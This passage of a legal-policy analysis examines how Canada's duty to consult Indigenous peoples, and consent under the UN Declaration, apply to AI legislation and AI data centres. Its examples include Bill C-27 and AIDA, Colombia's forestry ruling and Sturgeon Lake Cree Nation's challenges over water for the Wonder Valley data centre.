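The ruling does not cover regulations, the detailed rules that ministers or the cabinet make under a statute. Justice Karakatsanis called making them "clearly executive rather than parliamentary", and Justice Abella would have applied the duty to all lawmaking, so five judges' reasons support a duty to consult before regulations are made. Ogden, a lawyer for Ontario's government, thinks the duty is most likely to arise if a regulation is meant to limit a particular community's rights, and less likely if any effect on rights is incidental. He suggests that for a general regulation, it might be enough to notify every affected community and give each a reasonable way to respond. He also thinks the duty may begin while officials are still choosing a policy, before they draft the regulation.

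Decisions officials make under a statute remain subject to the duty to consult. Law Times' *Imposing consultation obligations on elected legislature might constrain it*, a digest of the case, notes that a treaty term requiring consultation before legislation is also still enforceable. A First Nation with such a term is in a much better position than the Mikisew Cree were.

An Indigenous people can also challenge a statute after it passes by arguing that it infringes a section 35 right. The Crown must then show that the law has a compelling and substantial purpose, that the harm is proportionate to that purpose, and that the infringement is consistent with the honour of the Crown and its fiduciary obligation to the people. If the Crown fails, the law is invalid, and Parliament cannot save it with the "notwithstanding" clause, which lets legislatures override some other constitutional rights.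 For example, a nation whose treaty lets it make its own child-services laws would have a serious case against a provincial law that required every child-protection agency, including the nation's own, to use one risk-scoring model.

Prior consultation helps the Crown justify a law that infringes an Indigenous right. The Supreme Court treated it as a separate requirement in *Tsilhqot'in Nation* (2014), but in the later *Mikisew Cree* decision most of the judges called it a factor or an important part of the justification. Justice Rowe said this still gives governments a "strong incentive" to consult. The incentive is probably weaker than that, because a people that alleges infringement has to prove its right, not just make a credible claim, and the statute usually operates in the meantime.

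### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

In June 2022, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new consumer privacy law, a law creating a privacy tribunal, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA was Canada's first attempt at a general AI law and was meant to regulate high-risk AI systems used in commerce.

The Canadian government held no public consultation on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) before introducing it in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) describes the widest consultation connected with the bill, a set of 30 roundtables on digital and data policy in 2018 with 580 participants, some of them Indigenous. No federal bill mentioned AI until 2022, and its appearance in C-27 surprised Canadian AI researchers. After the bill was introduced, Innovation, Science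 and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on it, nine of them with civil society groups.

In October 2023, the Assembly of First Nations (AFN), which advocates for more than 600 First Nations, sent the parliamentary committee a brief, *Bill C-27* (2023), objecting that there had been no nation-to-nation consultation. It added that "Stakeholders are not rights holders, no matter how expert or experienced". The AFN relied on Article 19 of the UN Declaration, which covers legislative measures, and on the Crown's constitutional duties. A group of civil society organisations agreed in OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, which calls the lack of meaningful consultation with Indigenous peoples the most troubling part of the government's failure to consult.

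Most of the AFN's objections concerned the content of the bill. AIDA defined harm as harm to individuals, so damage to a people's culture or security would not have counted. The privacy part would have allowed companies to use data without consent for certain purposes once they had removed names. The AFN warned that someone could combine health or banking records with postal codes or Indian status (a person's registration under the Indian Act) and profile a whole community without identifying anyone in it. One permitted purpose was "socially beneficial" use. The AFN replied that governments had once used similar language to describe the residential schools where they sent Indigenous children taken from their families.

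AIDA also exempted national defence and the intelligence services, and the cabinet could have exempted other departments or police forces by regulation. The commissioner enforcing AIDA would have reported to the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry. The AFN asked for an independent commissioner and a clause stating that nothing in the legislation reduced First Nations' rights. It also raised the possibility of a First Nations privacy commissioner.

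First Nations got a limited hearing, from a committee that could still amend the bill. But by then the government had settled the bill's structure, and a definition of harm is hard to change once enforcement, penalties and exemptions depend on it. The Haida faced the same timing problem with cutting permits, although in the bill's case no court would have found a breach of the duty to consult.

The duty to consult might eventually have applied to more of AIDA if regulations, rather than the bill itself, had defined which systems were high-risk. Wald, in a paper for First Nations leaders published by the Chiefs of Ontario, explains that the original bill left this definition to regulations. Five judges' reasoning in *Mikisew Cree* would have supported consultation on those regulations. A proposed amendment would then have put seven categories of use into the bill, including hiring, the provision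 of services and biometric identification. This would have given the public more certainty about what the law covered. It would also have meant that Parliament, which does not have to consult, set the initial list instead of the cabinet, which may have to. The cabinet could still have changed the list later.

The AFN warned that litigation was likely. *First Nations, Jim Balsillie slam government over lack of consultation* (Karadeglija, 2024) reported that it repeated the threat at the committee's hearings in February 2024. The AFN's brief suggested that a lawsuit could suspend the legislation entirely. This looks optimistic after *Mikisew Cree*, because no court was likely to stop the bill. Once it passed, a First Nation would have had to prove that section 35 protects the data at stake and that the law infringed that right. A challenge to the regulations would have been more promising.

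No court had to decide the question, because the bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that the bill's defects, including the thin consultation, caused so much criticism and delay that it ran out of time. If they are right, the lack of proper consultation contributed to the bill's failure even without a court ruling, though objections from industry critics, academics and civil society would have slowed the bill even if the government had consulted First Nations properly.

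### The AI strategy and the privacy bill of 2026

Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. In September the government announced a task force to advise on a national AI strategy, and in October ISED invited public comments. In a resolution of 3 December, *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFN's chiefs noted that the AFN had no seat on the task force. They called on the government to obtain free, prior and informed consent from First Nations before using AI to deliver services in ways that may affect First Nations. Their examples included health benefits and Jordan's Principle, which is meant to stop funding disputes from delaying services to First Nations children. They also directed the AFN to develop its own national strategy by December 2026.

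A seat would have helped, but it would not have been consultation in the legal sense. The AFN is an advocacy organisation, and it said in its brief on C-27 that each First Nation alone could speak definitively about the amendments it needed.

The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports more than 11,000 submissions and advice from 28 task force members, and says the government "heard from First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders". The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists "Indigenous partners" with the provinces, industry and the public as groups whose continuing collaboration the strategy needs. This wording treats Indigenous peoples as stakeholders, but the strategy was probably still lawful. Because it is executive conduct,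 *Mikisew Cree* does not exempt it from the duty to consult. However, its general promises would probably not trigger that duty under the *Haida* test, for the same reason that a national computing subsidy would not.

The strategy promised new privacy and online safety laws, according to Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy*, and the privacy bill, Bill C-36, followed eleven days later. It is the government's third attempt to replace its private-sector privacy law, according to Karadeglija's *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week* (2026). The bill includes rights concerning automated decisions and fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue. Law professor Michael Geist estimates that it will not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*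 (2026).

It is unclear whether ministers consulted First Nations on the text of C-36. If they relied on the open call for comments on the strategy, the AFN's complaint about the 2018 roundtables would apply again almost word for word. But the long delay leaves time to consult on any regulations.

### Checking laws against the UN Declaration

Seven judges refused to impose a duty to consult on the legislative process, but Parliament can adopt its own procedures. Section 5 of the federal UN Declaration Act comes close to such a procedure by requiring the government, "in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples", to take all measures necessary to make Canada's laws consistent with the Declaration. The Act sets out no method for checking whether a bill is consistent, so each department decides for itself how to check.

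Justice Canada's *Section 5 consistency assessments of laws and regulations* covers departments' work in the year to the end of March 2026. Departments assessed nine of the 16 substantive bills of general application. The list includes no AI bill and no consumer privacy bill. Bill C-36 came too late to be included and should appear, if at all, in the next list.

Three of the 16 bills concern data or digital systems. Health Canada assessed Bill S-5, which is meant to make health software from different vendors work together. A parallel check against modern treaties found that Indigenous peoples' custody of their own health data was a relevant concern, and the department says it has discussed data sovereignty with Indigenous organisations. The other two were a cyber security bill and a bill on "lawful access", meaning the powers of police and intelligence agencies to obtain data. Public Safety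 Canada did not assess either of them, or its other two bills. The list gives no reason for the lawful access bill, which is striking given the AFN's fears about surveillance.

Even when officials complete an assessment, they may not involve any Indigenous people. When officials extended export licences for natural gas, they left Indigenous people out of the assessment because of cabinet and commercial confidentiality. Officials also left them out of the assessment of new rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, reasoning that the rules protect everyone in Canada, including Indigenous peoples. A department could make the same argument about almost any AI law, but AIDA's definition of harm shows that the argument is weak.

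### Colombia's forestry law and the Latin American AI bills

Colombia's Constitutional Court reached the opposite result from Canada's in judgment C-030 of 2008. Congress had passed a general forestry law in 2006 without consulting the Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities who live in many of the country's forests, and the court struck down the whole law for that reason. Colombia is a party to ILO Convention 169, and the court gives constitutional force to the treaty's duty to consult on legislative measures.

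The court said the government should have put the bill before the communities through bodies that really represented them, explained how it might affect them, and given them an effective opportunity to respond. General public debate on the bill could not replace this consultation. The court held that general principles for managing forests would inevitably affect the land where those communities live, even though the law included provisions protecting their autonomy.

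The Colombian judges reviewed a finished law rather than supervising Congress while it debated, so their approach avoids much of what worried Justice Karakatsanis. It is close to what Justice Abella proposed, except that she preferred a declaration to striking a law down. The drawback is that judges can strike down an entire statute, including parts nobody objects to. South Africa's courts also examine how laws are made, enforcing a constitutional duty to involve the public in legislation.

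Under the Colombian rule, a law requires special consultation only if it affects the communities directly, not if it affects all citizens in the same way. That direct effect was easy to see in the case of forests. Most of an ordinary AI statute, such as a rule that chatbots must identify themselves, would probably not require consultation. A chapter on who may license traditional songs for AI training, or on automated decisions about communal land, would be much more likely to require it.

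Brazil, Chile and Colombia are parties to the Convention, and all three have had AI bills before their legislatures. Brazil's Senate passed one in December 2024, Chile's government introduced one in May 2024, and Colombia's government sent one to Congress in 2025. It is unclear whether any of these bills went through Indigenous consultation. Brazil's began with a commission of jurists that held public hearings, but under the reasoning in C-030 those hearings would not count as consultation. The Brazilian bill's provisions on paying copyright holders for works used to train AI probably give an Indigenous people its easiest argument that the law affects it directly, because its oldest songs and stories may have no individual author to pay.

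## Data centres and the duty to consult

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, wants to build a campus of AI data centres called Wonder Valley in north-western Alberta. *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026) puts its cost at about $70 billion and its capacity at 7.5 gigawatts, while *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) puts the capacity at nine gigawatts. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, a people of about 4,000 with treaty rights in the area, has gone to court three times over the province's handling of the project. The approvals came in pieces, and the nation struggled to find out who was deciding what. No judge has yet decided whether Alberta owed the nation consultation on the water.

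### How Wonder Valley got its water

In 2020 Alberta announced a plan to sell up to 7,000 acres of Crown land to the Municipal District of Greenview, a rural municipality, for an industrial park. The Alberta Environmental Appeals Board, the tribunal that hears appeals against environmental permits, gives the fullest account of what followed in its ruling *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Designated Director under the Water Act* (2026). Sturgeon Lake told the board that it had raised 57 concerns about water when the province consulted it on the land sale. Officials said they would consider these later, once somebody applied for a specific project under the Water Act.

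Greenview then applied to take 24 million cubic metres of water a year from the Smoky River. *First Nation’s lawsuit challenging license to divert water to Kevin O’Leary’s data* (Mach, 2026) reports that the province concluded Greenview would have to consult Sturgeon Lake, but that Greenview did not. In February 2024 the province still issued a preliminary certificate for the full amount. Such a certificate gives no right to take water, and a minister later told the nation that appropriate consultation would have to take place before any licence was issued.

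On 15 November 2024 Greenview asked Alberta's Aboriginal Consultation Office, which decides whether a project requires consultation and how much, about a smaller withdrawal of six million cubic metres. Six days later, without asking Sturgeon Lake, the office concluded that the effects on treaty rights and traditional land use would be "negligible", so no consultation was necessary. In December the province, Greenview and O'Leary announced the data centre project and cited water as one reason for choosing the site.

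The nation wrote to Alberta's premier in January 2025 to ask whether a water licence existed. The minister for Indigenous relations replied on 14 February that nobody had submitted a further application. But Walker (2026) points out in *O’Leary Digital appeal adds new front to Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation’s water* that Greenview had applied four days earlier. The province issued the licence on 7 April. Two days later the nation's representatives met several ministers, asked for the preliminary certificate and received a copy of the new licence instead. They did not see the November assessment until January 2026, after the appeals board ordered its disclosure.

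For public notice, Alberta treated the six million cubic metres as part of the original 24 million, but for consultation it treated them as a new and much smaller request. The official who issued the smaller licence waived public notice because Greenview had already advertised the larger application, online in 2021 and in a local newspaper in 2022. The smaller licence is also only interim, and the province will cancel it if it grants the full amount. This gives Sturgeon Lake a decent argument that there was only ever one withdrawal, on which the province had already said the nation was entitled to be heard.

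### Is the harm negligible?

Alberta responds that the river is very large. About 10.8 billion cubic metres flow down the Smoky each year, and the licence covers about 0.0556 percent of that. The official compared this to taking a small cup of water from a full bathtub, which is about right, since the same fraction of a 150-litre bath is roughly 80 millilitres. Greenview may pump only from mid-April to mid-November, from a removable barge, at no more than 0.56 cubic metres a second. It must pump less when the river is low and stop when it is very low. A survey found no spawning habitat for salmon or trout at the pumping site.

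This is a serious answer, and the First Nations in *Rio Tinto* lost on much the same point about water levels. But by the same arithmetic, the full 24 million cubic metres would be only about 0.2 percent of the river's yearly flow, and Alberta thought that amount did require consultation. Alberta would have to explain why the threshold falls between two such small fractions. The nation's concerns also go beyond average flow: it told the board of drought, wildfire, and ceremonial sites about five kilometres downstream, and said its members drink from this watershed.

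Sturgeon Lake appealed the licence to the board in May 2025. The board dismissed the appeal on 2 April 2026 and gave its reasons two weeks later. It accepted that the nation's members hunt, fish, trap and gather near the pumping site. But to appeal, the nation also needed some evidence of a reasonable possibility that this licence would directly harm them, and the board found none. It contrasted the case with that of the Woodland Cree First Nation, which had earlier won the right to appeal against a peat operation. That project, about 16 kilometres from the Woodland Cree's reserves, would have disturbed 492 hectares and drained wetlands. Greenview's pumping site covers a few hundred square metres and is 63 kilometres from Sturgeon Lake's reserves.

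The nation replied that it lacked evidence because nobody had consulted it. If consulted, it said, it would have visited the site, interviewed elders and trapline holders, and hired experts on water and wildlife. The board was not persuaded, because the nation had had more than seven months to do this on its own. That reasoning is fair for the interviews, but the nation received the province's file only in late January 2026, three weeks before it filed its arguments, and it had a $19 million deficit from wildfires. Consultation is supposed to produce this kind of evidence before a decision, often partly funded by others. Requiring a people to have the evidence before it can complain that it was not consulted makes it harder to challenge an official who skips consultation.

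The board's ruling does not settle whether Alberta owed a duty to consult. The board said it has no power to decide constitutional questions, including whether consultation was adequate. Its finding on harm will help the province in court, but a judge will apply a different test and may consider different evidence.

### The developer's attempt to end the case

Sturgeon Lake had applied for judicial review of the licence on 7 October 2025, naming Alberta and Greenview. In December O'Leary's company, O'Leary Digital, asked the Court of King's Bench, Alberta's trial court, to throw the case out. Under the court's rules, an applicant has six months to serve its papers on everyone the case directly affects. O'Leary Digital said it was directly affected and had received nothing. By then the six months had passed, so if the court agreed, the nation would probably have lost its chance to challenge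 the licence.

The company based its argument on a March 2025 contract to buy land from Greenview and later take over the licence. It claimed that Greenview was already holding the licence for the company's benefit. But only five pages were legible in the copy of the 59-page contract it gave the court, and one of its directors refused to produce the rest.

Justice Johal dismissed O'Leary Digital's application on 13 August 2026, calling the company's link to the licence "contingent and speculative". The judge also had to consider when Sturgeon Lake could have known about the company. In response to a request for documents, the company had told the nation that it had not yet made a final decision to go ahead. The judge held that the company "cannot withhold basic information and then blame SLCN" for not discovering it. The company may not take part in the case even as an intervenor, who can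 make arguments without being a party.

O'Leary Digital appealed on 21 August and says the ruling does not change its plans. Greenview says the redactions protect other firms' commercial information, and it may release more as the sale proceeds. A judge would usually want to hear from the company that stands to lose its water, but here, as the legal scholar Nigel Bankes told Walker, the company chose the redactions that kept the court from seeing whether its rights had taken effect. Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues After Alberta Court Decides* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, warns other developers that it is risky to leave a third party to obtain their approvals, because a developer that takes part itself can spot a consultation problem earlier.

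### The autumn applications and what remains open

In September 2026 Sturgeon Lake filed a second application for judicial review, this one challenging Alberta's decision to exempt Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment. The nation calls the exemption irrational, unfair and a breach of the province's constitutional obligations. The province says that data centres do not need such assessments. This case may be the most important of the three, because an assessment would normally examine the combined effects of the whole campus's water use, heat, emissions and traffic.

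The third application, in October, concerns how much consultation Sturgeon Lake gets on the project plans. Alberta accepts that it should consult, but it chose the lowest level of consultation and gave the nation 15 working days to respond, which is very little time to find an engineer who can read the plans. Because Sturgeon Lake's rights come from a treaty and need no further proof, Alberta has to justify such light consultation mainly by showing that the harm would be slight. That looks difficult for one of the largest industrial projects in the country.

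The Court of King's Bench was due to hear the water case in December 2026. The Alberta items in First Peoples Law's news digest for 2 to 8 December include nothing about it, so the hearing had probably not taken place by then. The licence remains valid. No court has ruled on whether the province had to consult before issuing it, on the exemption from assessment, or on the 15 days. The August ruling also did not settle whether a municipality may collect approvals for a private company that arrives later.

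### One project, many decisions

Sturgeon Lake's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, accuses Alberta of using the municipality to move the project along while evading its own duties. Nobody has proved that intention, and Greenview had wanted an industrial park for years before O'Leary appeared. The effect on the nation is much the same either way:

| Decision | Consultation with Sturgeon Lake | Position in early December 2026 |
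| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of Crown land for the park | Held in 2020 and 2021, with water left for later | At least part of the land transferred |
| Preliminary certificate for 24 million cubic metres | Required by the province, but Greenview held none | Issued, with no full licence yet |
| Licence for six million cubic metres | Unnecessary, according to the province | Valid, under challenge since October 2025 |
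| Exemption from environmental assessment | Inadequate, according to the nation | Under challenge since September 2026 |
| Project plans | Lowest level, 15 working days | Under challenge since October 2026 |

The answer at the land sale was that it was too early to discuss water, and when the water licence came up, the answer was that the amount was too small to matter. Greenview also told the appeals board that the harms Sturgeon Lake described related to the industrial park as a whole, and that future developers would need their own industrial approvals. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they leave no point at which anyone has to discuss the whole project with the nation while it can still be changed.

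The duty still applies when a municipality holds the licence, because the province issued it. But the arrangement separates the licence from the data centre that will use the water, since on paper Greenview was setting up a water utility for an industrial park that could have any tenants. The nation's best reply is *Haida*, which required consultation on the logging licence and not just on the later permits. A water licence does not by itself put a data centre into operation, but it does settle that water will be available, and O'Leary Digital's purchase of some of the land depended on getting the licence.

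There is a sensible case for consulting in stages, because nobody can assess the noise or heat of buildings that haven't been designed, and *Rio Tinto* excludes speculative harm. The province could have met both concerns by consulting on what the licence committed it to, which was a large water user at this place with a known plan to take four times as much. The announcement came three weeks after the November assessment and four months before the licence, so by April 2025 officials could hardly have been guessing about the purpose.

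An Indigenous people can also wait and sue over accumulated damage. In 2021 a British Columbia judge held that the province had breached Treaty 8, which also covers Sturgeon Lake, by permitting so much industry that the Blueberry River First Nations could no longer meaningfully exercise their treaty rights. The ruling does not bind Alberta's courts. The case also relied on damage from decades of wells, roads and logging, so a lawsuit like it is a poor substitute for being consulted before a project is built.

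### When the decision is private or local

Alberta at least issued a provincial licence that the nation could challenge. A project is harder to challenge when the developer mostly needs private contracts and municipal permission, as in the dispute over an AI data centre that the telecommunications company Bell is developing near Regina, Saskatchewan. Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation plans to step up its calls for the federal and provincial governments to answer for the project, according to a CTV News headline in the First Peoples Law digest. It makes sense for the nation to focus on those governments, because Bell owes no duty to consult and a rural municipality that rezones a field probably owes none either. British Columbia's Court of Appeal held in 2012 that the city of Salmon Arm did not have to consult the Neskonlith band about a shopping centre on a floodplain, partly because municipalities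 lack the powers and resources to consult properly.

Standing Buffalo therefore needs to find a Crown decision. The most promising one may be the decision to supply electricity, because the province owns SaskPower, its main utility. The Supreme Court treated a provincial utility's power contract as Crown conduct in *Rio Tinto*. The nation would still have to show that supplying this data centre could harm a right, for instance because a new power line would cross land it uses. Its claim is also less settled than Sturgeon Lake's, because the Dakota never signed any of the treaties by which the Crown acquired the prairies. If the site is private farmland and the power comes over existing lines, the duty might not arise.

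The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, in western New York, has a similar problem. A county development agency runs an industrial park beside its reservation, and in 2025 approved a data centre in the park. In the United States, federal agencies must consult tribes before they license or fund work that may affect places of cultural or religious importance to them, but a county agency has no such duty. The nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued mainly under New York's environmental review law, which protects neighbours of any kind. The agency withdrew its approval, which gave the nation time and a fresh review but no recognised right to be consulted. Later that year the developer, Stream, proposed a much larger campus, of about 500 megawatts.

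Brazil is bound by Convention 169, so the Anacé people of its north-eastern coast have a stronger legal position. In 2025 they objected that nobody had consulted them about a data centre in Caucaia, near the port of Pecém, which the wind-power company Casa dos Ventos was developing for TikTok. The state's environment agency had licensed it based on a simplified environmental report. The site is in an export-processing zone and not in a recognised Indigenous reserve, but the Convention also covers land that a people traditionally uses. The Anacé have reason to distrust promises about this coast, because the state had earlier moved many of their families to make way for an oil refinery that Petrobras, the national oil company, then cancelled. They took their complaint about the data centre to federal prosecutors, but TikTok confirmed in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion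 reais in the project.

These disputes suggest that the wording of the duty matters less than which body takes the decisive step and how early it does so. A treaty requires good-faith consultation with the Anacé. The Tonawanda Seneca have no such protection against a county agency, but they got an approval withdrawn because New York's ordinary environmental law applied to the agency making the decision.

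### From objection to ownership

Even where the duty to consult gives an Indigenous people no veto, it can give them bargaining power. Suppose a developer has spent $5 billion on a site, financed at 8 percent a year. Each year that a lawsuit delays construction costs the developer $400 million, not counting lost customers. A nation's agreement to the project makes such a lawsuit much less likely, and lenders may require that agreement before they provide funding. The developer can therefore afford to offer jobs, a share of the revenue or part ownership, even if it expects to win in court.

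Canadian power companies already work this way. According to another headline in the same digest, First Nations have taken a stake in the Waasigan project, a transmission line in north-western Ontario. In 2025 the Woodland Cree, who had fought the peat operation, announced plans with the company Sovereign Digital Infrastructure for a 650-megawatt data centre campus near Peace River, in northern Alberta. A nation can consistently oppose one project and own another. If it owns part of a data centre, it can help decide where the water comes from, and it shares in the profit if the venture succeeds.

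Greenview proposed a memorandum of understanding to Sturgeon Lake in February 2024. The nation rejected it, saying that Greenview had drafted it alone, and in May asked for meaningful discussions to continue. Six months later, Greenview went to the consultation office about the smaller licence. After the office found that no consultation was necessary, Greenview had much less reason to improve its offer. How much bargaining power the duty gives a nation depends on whether the developer expects a court to enforce it.

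Ownership also has drawbacks. A nation that has borrowed to buy its share will lose money if it later objects to an expansion, and companies often offer benefits in return for a promise not to oppose the project. Nor can a nation agree on behalf of others. If another First Nation fishes downstream of an Indigenous-owned data centre, the Crown still has to consult that nation, and the Indigenous owner may end up on the developer's side.

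### How much a site is worth as leverage over AI

Control over a site gives a people real influence over a data centre but little over AI. If Wonder Valley failed, the companies that might have rented its computers could train the same models in Texas or the Persian Gulf, and people in Alberta could still use them over the internet. The harm that the duty addresses would affect another river instead. A US town that votes against a data centre is in the same position.

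Moving a project can be difficult and slow, though. Few places can offer thousands of acres, a large supply of natural gas and a river with water to spare, and a company racing its competitors may care more about losing a year than about the price of land. A refusal matters most when suitable sites are scarce. Several nations could have more influence by acting together, for example if the First Nations of Treaty 8 agreed on common terms for every large campus in the region. Developers could still go elsewhere, and Alberta, which wants the investment, would have a strong reason to help them find land where no nation had agreed to those terms.

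Even an Indigenous people in a strong bargaining position would find it hard to negotiate over what the computers do. At Wonder Valley, a municipality holds the water licence for a developer that would presumably rent its buildings to AI companies. Those companies decide which models to train and on whose data, but they take no part in talks about a pump on the Smoky River, and the law of accommodation would not bring them in. A judge could order more talks about water but would have no basis for limiting how capable a model may become.

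A contract could go further than the law requires. A host nation might ask for computing time for its own language projects, or for a rule that no tenant may train AI models on the nation's recordings without permission. A large campus could easily provide the computing time, probably at very little cost. The rule would be harder to enforce, because the nation cannot inspect the machines to see what is running on them, and a tenant could do the forbidden training at another site.

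## Consent under the UN Declaration

Even if Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wins all three of its cases over Wonder Valley, Alberta could consult the Nation properly and then approve the project. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples seems to offer more than a right to be consulted, because several of its articles mention free, prior and informed consent. How much more it offers depends largely on the meaning of the phrase "in order to obtain".

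### What the articles require

Six of the Declaration's 46 articles bear most directly on consent and AI. The AI cases in the last column are hypothetical.

| Article | Subject | What the state must do | Possible AI case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Moving a people off its land | Not do it without consent and agreed compensation | Clearing a village for a reservoir that powers data centres |
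| 18 | Decisions that would affect a people's rights | Let the people take part through representatives it chooses | Designing a child-welfare risk score |
| 19 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect a people | Consult and cooperate in good faith in order to obtain consent | Passing an AI statute or automating benefits |
| 29(2) | Hazardous materials on a people's land | Take effective measures to ensure that nobody stores or dumps them there without consent | Burying toxic waste from discarded servers |
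| 31 | Heritage, traditional knowledge and intellectual property in them | Recognise and protect the people's right to control them | Training a model on recorded songs |
| 32(2) | Projects affecting land and resources | Consult and cooperate in good faith in order to obtain consent before approval | Licensing river water for a data centre |

Articles 10 and 29(2) prohibit certain actions without consent. For example, a government cannot relocate a village unless the people who live there agree. Article 18 gives a right to take part in decisions but does not mention consent. Articles 19 and 32(2) require the government to consult in order to obtain consent, but neither specifies what happens if consent is refused.

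The grammar of Article 19 is ambiguous because the phrase "before adopting and implementing" could modify either "obtain" or "consult". If it modifies "obtain", the government needs consent before it adopts a law, but if it modifies "consult", the government only has to consult first.

Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions. It doesn't mention consent, but a right to control something normally includes the right to refuse its use by others. Article 11 also requires states to provide redress when others have taken a people's cultural or intellectual property without its free, prior and informed consent. A people that objects to an AI company copying its songs therefore has a fairly strong argument from the text, perhaps stronger than the argument against a mine. However, the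 Declaration places these obligations on states, not companies.

### A duty to try for agreement

Governments usually read "in order to obtain" as stating an aim. On this reading, a ministry must try in good faith to get an Indigenous people's agreement, but it has not broken the rule if it fails.

The drafting history supports the reading that states must seek consent, but need not obtain it, before adopting laws that affect Indigenous peoples. In 1994 a group of UN experts approved a draft under which states "shall obtain" consent before adopting such laws. Governments later replaced this with a duty to consult in order to obtain consent. They kept Article 10's flat prohibition on relocation without consent, so they evidently chose not to make consent a condition for these laws. The softer wording still did not satisfy Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, the only four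 states to vote against the Declaration in 2007. Canada objected, among other things, that consent might work as a veto. All four have since endorsed the Declaration.

A duty to seek consent can still be demanding. A ministry that sincerely hopes for consent has to offer terms the Indigenous people concerned might accept, and it should be willing to drop the plan. ILO Convention 169 sets much the same aim for consultation.

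A people that knows the ministry can go ahead without its consent may bargain over jobs and compensation for a project it does not want, because otherwise it would get the project without either. It is hard to call such an agreement "free". If consent is not required, the Declaration's mention of it would also add little to what *Haida* already requires in Canada, at least where the Crown owes deep consultation.

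### Consent where the harm is serious

In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights made the consent requirement depend on the size of the harm. The Saramaka live in the interior of Suriname and descend from Africans who escaped slavery there. Between 1997 and 2004 the state gave companies logging and mining concessions in Saramaka territory, and the Saramaka argued that the concessions violated their right to property under the American Convention on Human Rights.

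The court agreed and set three safeguards for any such concession. The state had to ensure that the Saramaka took part effectively, including through consultation, give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent experts assess the environmental and social impact beforehand. For a large-scale project with a major impact on the territory, the state also had to obtain the Saramaka's free, prior and informed consent, according to their own customs. The judges cited Article 32 of the UN Declaration, which the General Assembly had adopted that September. But their ruling rests on a treaty, so it binds Suriname in a way the Declaration alone does not.

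The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (EMRIP), which advises the Human Rights Council, took a similar position in its 2018 study of consent. James Anaya, then the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, had written in 2009 that a significant, direct impact creates a strong presumption that a project should not proceed without consent.

This approach makes sense of the Declaration as a whole because it treats relocation and hazardous waste as the two clearest examples of a general principle rather than as isolated exceptions. Flooding the only valley where a people can fish may do as much damage as moving its houses, and it would be odd to require consent for storing a small amount of hazardous waste but not for the flood. The approach also resembles the Canadian spectrum, except that at the top of the scale the people can refuse.

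But Articles 19 and 32(2) don't mention a scale, and governments could have written in a consent requirement for every grave harm if they had meant to impose one. A more practical problem is who measures the harm. Alberta called the effects of the smaller water withdrawal at Wonder Valley "negligible" without asking Sturgeon Lake. The whole campus would very probably count as a large-scale project under *Saramaka*, but a single water licence might not. A state could therefore avoid needing consent by dividing a project into small enough pieces, unless a court insisted on assessing them together.

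### A right to refuse

Many Indigenous advocates start from Article 3, which recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination. If a people governs itself, they argue, others need its permission to use its land, just as a foreign company needs a country's permission to mine there. They can also appeal to the ordinary meaning of "consent". A surgeon who talks with a patient in good faith to obtain consent to an operation still may not operate if the patient refuses.

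This argument is persuasive for a people's own land and knowledge, but less so for Article 19, which covers any law that "may affect" a people. Canada has more than 600 First Nations, and on this reading one nation's refusal could stop a federal AI statute that affects every Canadian, whereas the patient's refusal mostly affects the patient. A right to refuse probably has to be narrower for general laws than for a mine on a people's territory. It could be broadest for a people's songs and stories, because a company that cannot train AI on them loses very little.

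Much of the dispute over whether a consent requirement amounts to a "veto" comes from using the word in two ways. It can mean an absolute power to block a decision for any reason, without review, or it can mean that a refusal normally settles the matter. Few advocates need to claim the absolute power, since Article 46 allows the state to limit the Declaration's rights where strictly necessary to respect the rights of others or to meet the most compelling needs of a democratic society. When officials insist that consent is "not a veto", they are often denying the absolute power, but they may then act as though they had also shown that a refusal doesn't normally settle the matter.

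Calling a refusal a "veto" also implies that the decision belongs to the government and that the Indigenous people is interfering with it. People don't usually say that a homeowner who declines to sell has vetoed the sale, even though the state can sometimes expropriate the house. EMRIP's 2018 study treated the argument over vetoes as largely a distraction. It suggested that a state that proceeds after a refusal enters a legal grey area and risks challenges in court.

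There is still disagreement about what a state must prove when a people refuses a project such as a mine. If the state only has a duty to seek consent, it must show that it negotiated honestly. If the people has a right to refuse, the state must show that overriding the refusal is strictly necessary. That would be very difficult to show for an ordinary copper mine, and even harder for a data centre that the developer could build elsewhere.

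### Kebaowek and the nuclear landfill

Canadian courts have come closest to testing Article 29(2) in a dispute over Chalk River, a nuclear research site in Ontario. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the federal regulator, approved a landfill for nuclear waste there in 2024. Kebaowek First Nation, an Algonquin people, says the site is on its traditional territory. It argued that the commission should have considered the UN Declaration when judging whether the Crown had consulted enough.

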